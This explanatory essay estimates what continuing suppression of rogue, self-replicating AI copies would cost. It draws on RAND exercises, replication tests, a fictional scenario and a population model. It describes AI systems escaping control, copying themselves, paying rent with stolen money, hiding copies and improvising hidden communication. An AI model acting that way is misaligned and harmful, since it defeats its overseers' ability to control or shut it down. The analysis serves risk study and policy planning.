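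*The 'War Games' Problem*, by a law scholar, argues that AI agents don't go rogue at all. Software with a fixed objective will pursue every route that its makers have not ruled out, and computer scientists have known this for decades. On this view, calling an agent "rogue" excuses companies by suggesting that they could have done little to prevent what it did.

If these critics are right, the cheapest option is to secure the test environment before anything gets out. The developer would pay most of the cost, which would be small compared with that of tracking down copies around the world. Removing the fire ants near Auckland airport early was cheap for the same reason. But better test security doesn't help with models whose weights are already public, such as the ones in Anthropic's replication tests.

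John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the AP that a takeover of the internet is unlikely anytime soon because the smartest models need huge data centres, and few places could host a runaway copy. He said the fear would be more realistic if there were evidence that models could replicate on other systems. Tests that Anthropic published about three weeks later partly support him, because the only openly available model that completed the sequence was far too large for the devices it reached.

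A large model could still rent its hardware. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told the AP that a system might contact a cloud provider and pay for its own computing, perhaps with Bitcoin. Cloud companies would then have to do most of the work of suppressing it, by checking who their customers are. If the system ran on a botnet of television boxes instead, that work would fall to internet providers and households.

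Some organisations can also secure their systems faster than others. The AP notes that a company like Google could strengthen its defences against AI attacks, while schools, hospitals and water treatment systems may need years to patch theirs. Organisations that had no part in building the models would therefore bear much of the cost.

### Emergency measures

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has looked at what governments could do if prevention failed badly. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers a rogue AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He examines three responses that one country might carry out quickly and alone:

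- A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse comes from a nuclear weapon that explodes far above the ground, and can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area.
- A global internet shutdown would cut the connections that a rogue AI needs to spread and coordinate.
- Specialised "tool AI" would hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computers.

Vermeer concluded that none of these options is a reliable or effective answer, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), which lists great uncertainty, catastrophic collateral damage and severe practical barriers among the problems. According to the Ukrainian news site 112.ua, governments could interfere with the protocols that route traffic between networks, but the internet has so many cables and so much built-in redundancy that shutting it down may be practically impossible. The site also warns that a rogue AI might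 turn a counter-AI to its own advantage.

World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so a shutdown that reduced it by a tenth would cost roughly $27 billion a day, or $190 billion a week. Suppose a week offline had a one-in-ten chance of removing the rogue AI for good. By the eradication rule, at a 3% discount rate, the shutdown would be worthwhile only if removing the AI saved more than about $57 billion a year forever. The chance of success may be lower than one in ten, because copies stored on disconnected machines would still be there when the network came back.

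The calculation leaves out deaths, such as those in hospitals that lost their systems. An electromagnetic pulse would be even harder to justify, because it would destroy equipment people need for recovery and leave copies of the AI in other regions untouched.

All three are emergency measures for a catastrophe, and their costs can't be turned into a yearly budget. No government could shut down the internet every year, the way crews treat streams for lampreys. Only a counter-AI could plausibly become routine, as antivirus software did, but Vermeer assesses it as a response to a crisis.

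### What officials would need first

Officials would have to know what they were dealing with before they could choose a response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

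Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. A threat of retaliation might work against a government, for example, but there is no government to threaten if the attacker is a runaway program. They therefore stressed the need to identify the attacker quickly.

Many also thought current capabilities would be insufficient. They said an effective response might be nearly impossible if the attacker really was a rogue AI, because the AI had already spread so widely in the scenario. RAND's designers chose how far it had spread, so this is a judgement about one severe case and does not show how likely such a case is.

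The participants had three priorities: rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, stronger critical infrastructure and a detailed response plan. A government has to pay for all of these before an attack. Analysts need salaries even in years without one, and a plan that nobody rehearses soon goes out of date. The exercise is a better guide to recurring costs than the study of emergency measures, though RAND's summary doesn't include a cost for any of the three priorities.

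### Policing rogue AI in fiction

The most detailed picture of continuing suppression comes from fiction. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) is an alternative version of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast AI progress. In it, a developer openly releases a capable model in mid-2026. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others deliberately send out copies with starting money and instructions to multiply.

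In Ånestrand's scenario, about 100,000 rogue AIs are running by November 2026. Ånestrand assumes 70% of them exist to earn money, 20% wage cyberwarfare for governments, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% set out to do harm. The total reaches about a million by April 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027.

Governments in the story form teams to track the rogue AIs and shut them down. Removing every one would mean closing most of the world's data centres, which would be too disruptive, so the teams go after the most harmful AIs first. AI companies help, governments build systems to monitor computing power, and new laws make cloud providers verify their customers. Some countries ban payments to rogue AIs, while others welcome the extra labour.

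These are assumptions, but several have parallels in the control of pests and diseases. Officials tolerate a population they can't afford to remove, and countries that do little to control it keep spreading it to the others. Some cloud providers also profit from renting computers to rogue AIs and resist the new checks. In one episode, a provider or one of its employees finds a powerful stolen model on the provider's machines and sells access to it instead of reporting it.

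Ånestrand's story imagined 100,000 rogue AIs in November 2026, but that month has passed with no public sign of them. This doesn't prove that the story's mechanism is wrong, since he wrote it in May 2025 and may have been too early. Policing is temporary in the story. By early 2028, the United States and China are installing secure hardware to keep rogue AIs off the world's computers, and the most powerful rogue AI accepts a settlement that gives it territory in space.

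None of this material includes an estimate of what permanent suppression would cost. That includes RAND's summary of its exercise, the AP's report on Amodei's essay and the version of Ånestrand's story on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. An estimate would need at least the number of rogue AIs, the rate at which new ones appear and the cost of finding and removing each one. Ånestrand offers invented figures for the number and a rough growth path for the rate. The nearest real prices for finding and removing rogue AIs are those for clearing ordinary botnets.

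## What would a yearly bill for suppressing rogue AI look like?

We can put together a sample bill from the prices of similar work, using invented numbers where no price exists. The bill is an illustration, not a forecast, and is mainly useful for finding which items could grow large and under what assumptions.

The copies in this illustration rent their own hardware. GLM-5.2, the large openly available model in Anthropic's copying tests, takes up more than a terabyte, so each copy would need about 16 Nvidia H100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2.50 an hour per processor, a copy would have to pay about $350,000 a year in rent.

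| Item | Who would pay | Nearest existing cost | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Infrastructure operators, governments | $230 million a year for incident reports | Partial |
| Removal | Cloud and internet providers, owners | About $100 to clean a computer | Partial |
| Customer checks | Cloud providers | $0.3–172 million a year | Good on price |
| Chip tracking | Chip makers, exporters, governments | $2.4 million a year for officials | Poor |
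| Faster patching | Software companies, utilities, hospitals | $1 billion a year for writing patches | Poor |
| Defensive AI | Cloud and security companies | Processor rental | Unknown |
| International coordination | Governments | A few million dollars a year for lampreys | Poor |
| Residual damage | Victims | Losses to botnets | Poor |

### Detection and removal

The nearest published cost of detection is for a proposed US rule that would make operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, expected the rule to cost $2.6 billion over 11 years, or about $230 million a year. Industry would pay $1.4 billion of this and the federal government $1.2 billion, according to The Record. CISA expected more than 200,000 reports by 2033, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting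 of Cyber Incidents*. That works out at about $13,000 per report. A presidential order to reduce regulation could delay or narrow the final rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*.

Incident reports would help find an AI system that breaks into computers. If the system rents computers and pays for them, there is no victim to file a report, so cloud companies would have to find it among their own customers.

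Removal could be cheap, since cleaning one computer costs a little over $100 at Clayton's price, adjusted for inflation, and closing a rented account may cost less. But if the system has hidden copies elsewhere, someone has to find those too. Three specialists working on one case for four weeks at $200 an hour each would cost $96,000. The illustration therefore uses a range of $100 to $100,000 per removal.

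### Checks on customers

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), would require them to collect each customer's name, address, source of payment and internet addresses, and to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The department put the cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the department was unsure how many companies would be covered, so it assumed 25 for the low estimate and 1,837 for the high one. The cost per company varies much less, from about $11,000 to $93,000.

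One check would take an employee about 20 minutes, which costs $39 at the $118 an hour the department used for an operations manager. Checking a million new customers would therefore cost $39 million. Checking for rogue AI should cost about the same as checking for foreign spies, because the work is the same. Coverage is a bigger problem, because the proposal exempts American customers, and a rogue AI could use a stolen American identity or pay a person to open the account. Closing that gap would require checking every customer, and more thoroughly.

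A newer US rule applies to much larger customers. Since November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies from China, Russia and some 20 other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that puts the limit at about 750 H100s. Suppliers have to ask foreign data centres who their customers are, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. A data centre that already has the chips also needs permission if it later starts serving such companies above the limit, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). None of these accounts gives a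 cost.

If each copy of a rogue AI ran on 16 processors, 46 copies would fit under that limit. The rule also depends on where a customer has its headquarters, and a rogue AI has no headquarters. Still, a data centre that already keeps customer records could extend the checks for less money than one that would have to start keeping them.

### Tracking the chips

The Chip Security Act would make exporters of advanced AI chips adopt measures such as audits or location trackers. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026, and the Senate's annual defence bill contains a companion version, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026).

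The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would need ten more employees at $240,000 a year each, or $12 million over 2026–2031. That excludes most of the cost, because the office does not treat conditions on an export licence as a mandate and so did not estimate what exporters would spend. Legislators may not have a figure either, since an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have the Commerce Department analyse the costs.

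Supporters expect checks on the location of AI chips to cost little. In the simplest method, servers at known places time how long a chip takes to answer a signal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says this can locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, enough to tell which country it is in. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* calls such checks a low-cost deterrent but concedes that software versions are easier to fool than purpose-built hardware. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that the trackers could give attackers a way in. If so, the checks could add to the damage they are meant to reduce.

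A more basic problem is that location checks catch smuggled chips but would miss a rogue AI that rents chips, because rented chips stay where they are supposed to be. The bill also would not give anyone a way to switch a chip off remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes says only that the bill does not require them. Tracking would be more useful against a rogue AI that had obtained its own hardware or was running in an undeclared data centre.

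### Patching, defensive AI and coordination

The illustration leaves faster patching blank because it has no usable price. Anderson and colleagues' old figure of $1 billion a year covers only writing the patches. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that installing them can take years in power grids and water systems because the equipment has to run without interruption, it may depend on old software, and its maker may have gone out of business. In such cases, faster patching means buying new equipment. That equipment would also keep out human criminals, so only part of its cost belongs in this bill.

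The illustration assumes that defenders run one processor for defensive AI for every processor the rogue copies use, which adds another $350,000 a year per copy. That ratio is a guess. Scanning for a known program might take far fewer processors, and searching the world's software for weaknesses before an attacker finds them might take far more.

The bill includes 100 officials for international coordination, who would cost $24 million a year at the budget office's assumed $240,000 each. Lamprey control in the Great Lakes needs much less, but only two countries share the lakes, and both want to protect the fish. Some governments might profit from hosting rogue AI, and hiring more officials would not make them cooperate.

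The last item is residual damage. If a copy steals the money to pay its rent, its victims lose at least $350,000 a year. If it cost others 100 times what it took, roughly the ratio in the spam example, each copy would do $35 million of damage a year. This estimate is deliberately high, since much of the cost of spam was spending on filters rather than residual damage.

### A population that settles, or does not

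The number of copies depends on three rates. Suppose i new copies escape from developers or users each year, each existing copy makes g more a year, and defenders remove copies at a rate k. If k is 4, an average copy lasts three months. When there are N copies, the population changes at a yearly rate of

i + gN − kN.

It stops changing when this is zero, which gives

N = i/(k − g) and yearly removals = kN = ki/(k − g).

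With 100 escapes a year, k at 4 and g at 2, the population settles at 50. Defenders then remove 200 copies a year, half of them escapees and half made by other copies. If g nearly doubles to 3.9, the population settles at 1,000 and defenders remove 4,000 copies a year, 20 times as many.

The ratio g/k explains the jump. It is the average number of copies each copy makes before defenders remove it, and it corresponds to R₀(1 − p) for a disease. Each escape leads to two removals in all when the ratio is 0.5, and to 40 when it is 0.975.

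If g equals k, the population grows by 100 a year without end, and if g is higher, it grows exponentially. In both cases, the population never reaches a steady state and the yearly bill never stabilizes. Each case in the table starts with no copies.

| g (with k = 4) | Copies after 1 year | Copies after 10 years | Final population | Final yearly removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
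| 3.9 | 95 | 632 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 1,000 | no limit | no limit |
| 4.1 | 105 | 1,718 | no limit | no limit |

After one year, the last three cases are almost impossible to tell apart. Officials who counted about 100 copies would not know whether the bill would ever level off.

Faster removal can reduce the number of removals needed each year. If defenders raise k from 4 to 5 when g is 3.9, the population falls from 1,000 to 91 and yearly removals fall from 4,000 to about 455. Defenders could then pay more than eight times as much per removal and still spend less in total.

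Real rates might be much higher. For a household botnet whose copies double every four days, g is about 63 a year, and isolating customers as in the Mirai trial gives a k of about 66. With 100 escapes a year, about 38 copies would exist at any time, but defenders would have to remove some 2,500 a year. Without isolation, k would be about 35, well below g, and the population would grow exponentially.

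### Pricing the two cases

At $100 to $100,000 each, 200 removals cost between $20,000 and $20 million a year, and 4,000 removals cost between $400,000 and $400 million. The table adds the other items, in millions of dollars a year.

| Item | g = 2 (50 copies) | g = 3.9 (1,000 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0–230 | 0–230 |
| Customer checks | 0.3–172 | 0.3–172 |
| Chip tracking, officials only | 2.4 | 2.4 |
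| International coordination | 24 | 24 |
| Defensive AI | 18 | 350 |
| Removal | 0.02–20 | 0.4–400 |
| Residual damage | 18–1,750 | 350–35,000 |
| Total without patching | about 60–2,200 | about 730–36,000 |

The cost range for detection starts at zero because governments may run the reporting scheme anyway to deal with ordinary attackers. The totals are no more reliable than their inputs, most of which are assumptions.

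Even at $100,000 each, removals never make up much more than 1% of the total. At the upper end, most of the bill is residual damage, as it is for invasive species. Doubling the price of a removal would therefore barely change the total, but a small rise in g or fall in k could increase it many times over. Even $36 billion would be only about 15% of what Gartner expected organisations to spend on information security in 2026.

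### Where the comparison breaks down

Pests and parasites change by chance, over many generations. An AI system could change its methods after a single failure, as the Hugging Face agents did when they improvised a way to communicate. Removal methods would then quickly become less effective, and k would fall. But defenders can also adapt deliberately, and they can study a captured copy in a laboratory. Because both sides would keep adapting, research would be a larger share of the bill than it is for lampreys.

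Exact copying raises g, because a copy that learns a useful trick can pass it on in full. It also gives every copy the same weaknesses, so a test that detects one copy will detect all of them, at least until the copies start to alter themselves.

Unlike a lamprey, a rogue AI might be able to pay for its own habitat. Hendrycks and colleagues note that North Korea has taken billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, and suggest that an escaped AI could use similar methods to fund copies in scattered data centres. At about $960 a day per copy, a billion dollars would cover the rent of about 2,850 copies for a year. But large thefts attract police, and payments leave a trail. A copy would struggle to earn its rent through honest work because it would compete with companies selling the same model's output legally.

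Hiding may be the most serious difference, because the model treats every copy as equally easy to find. If one copy is impossible to find and multiplies at a g of 2, it will have about 22,000 descendants after five years, however quickly defenders remove the other copies. But a large population is harder to hide than a single copy. At 16 H100 processors per copy, those descendants would need some 350,000 processors, and each copy would draw about as much electricity as nine average American homes.

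This need for hardware and power also sets a ceiling that the simple model lacks. If there is room for at most M copies and growth slows as they fill it, a population with g above k levels off at about

N = M(1 − k/g).

If there is room for 100,000 copies, g is 8 and k is 4, about 50,000 copies persist and 200,000 are removed each year. The yearly bill is finite, but at up to $100,000 per removal, removals alone could cost up to $20 billion.

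Hardware controls leak, which raises the ceiling. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites an estimate that more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since 2022. Some of Nvidia's most powerful chips recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Smugglers did this with money and human helpers, so it doesn't prove that a rogue AI could. Better software may also let a capable model run on fewer chips.

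An escaped model's g should also fall as defences improve, since a copy from 2026 would face the defences of 2028. But new escapes would add newer models to the population every year, and some targets hardly improve, like the computers that stayed infected with Conficker for years.

Defenders will use AI too, and they can run it on far more hardware than a fugitive AI could rent, which should raise k. Hendrycks and colleagues argue, however, that defenders have to deal with every weakness because an attacker needs only one. They think the attacker's advantage is greatest in critical infrastructure and much smaller for software that gets frequent updates, such as web browsers. A larger defence might also raise i, because every defensive agent with wide access to computers could escape.

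### Could anyone suppress it at all?

Specialists disagree about whether a rogue AI would be a recurring expense or a disaster that no budget could contain.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives a reason to expect a recurring expense. Jackson, a researcher at RAND, expects harmful AI incidents to become a normal part of business and government. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, however good the safety devices. In the population model, this means that i never falls to zero.

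Jackson compares AI incidents to fires and describes four possible futures. In the mildest, small fires cost much less than AI earns, and in the worst, a firestorm costs far more. In the two between, costs and benefits nearly cancel out, so a small increase in resilience greatly increases the net gain. If a country gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $98 billion to incidents, cutting the losses by 5% raises its net gain from $2 billion to $6.9 billion. Jackson concludes that a country late to develop advanced AI but good at containing the damage could overtake the leader.

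His argument covers much more than rogue AI, including criminals' use of AI and unrest over lost jobs. He also chose the four futures to lie between abundance and extinction, so although they describe life with a chronic expense well, they aren't evidence that the expense would stay chronic.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people could not suppress a superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, if it were built with methods like today's. They believe it would pursue goals that nobody had chosen, outplan everyone who tried to stop it and kill everyone. On their view, no amount of money could raise k above g in the model, and there would be no yearly bill because nobody would survive.

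Hendrycks and colleagues come close to this view but are more tentative. They write that if one powerful system got loose, "there may be no wrestling back control". In their example, an escaped AI hacks humanoid robots and uses them to spread biological weapons. That plan depends on robots much more agile than the ones companies had when the paper was written. Hendrycks and colleagues say other plans could be faster and rely less on robots.

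Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that a model that struggles to pay for its servers would be a nuisance, and Jackson lists human extinction as one end of the range of outcomes. The two sides disagree about how capable an escaped system would be compared with its defenders. Jackson's approach works if defenders can keep finding and removing copies faster than the copies multiply, but Yudkowsky and Soares assume a system too far ahead for defenders to do that.

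Giving defenders equally capable AI would settle the matter in Jackson's favour only if they could rely on that AI to obey them, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny for superintelligence. The incidents of 2026 don't decide the question, because they involved systems that their developers could still switch off.

Both sides could also be right, one after the other. Suppose 100 systems escape each year and each has a one in 10,000 chance of being impossible to suppress. The chance of such an escape is about 1% a year, and about 26% over 30 years. The bill could look stable throughout that time. If such an escape cost only one year of world output, a 1% annual chance of it would be an expected loss of about $1 trillion a year, nearly 30 times the highest total in the illustration.

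The risk of an irreversible escape makes prevention more valuable relative to removal. Better removal lowers the cost of ordinary escapes but does nothing about a system that nobody can remove. Preventing half of all escapes would halve the number of ordinary copies and removals, and would also roughly halve the yearly chance of an irreversible escape.
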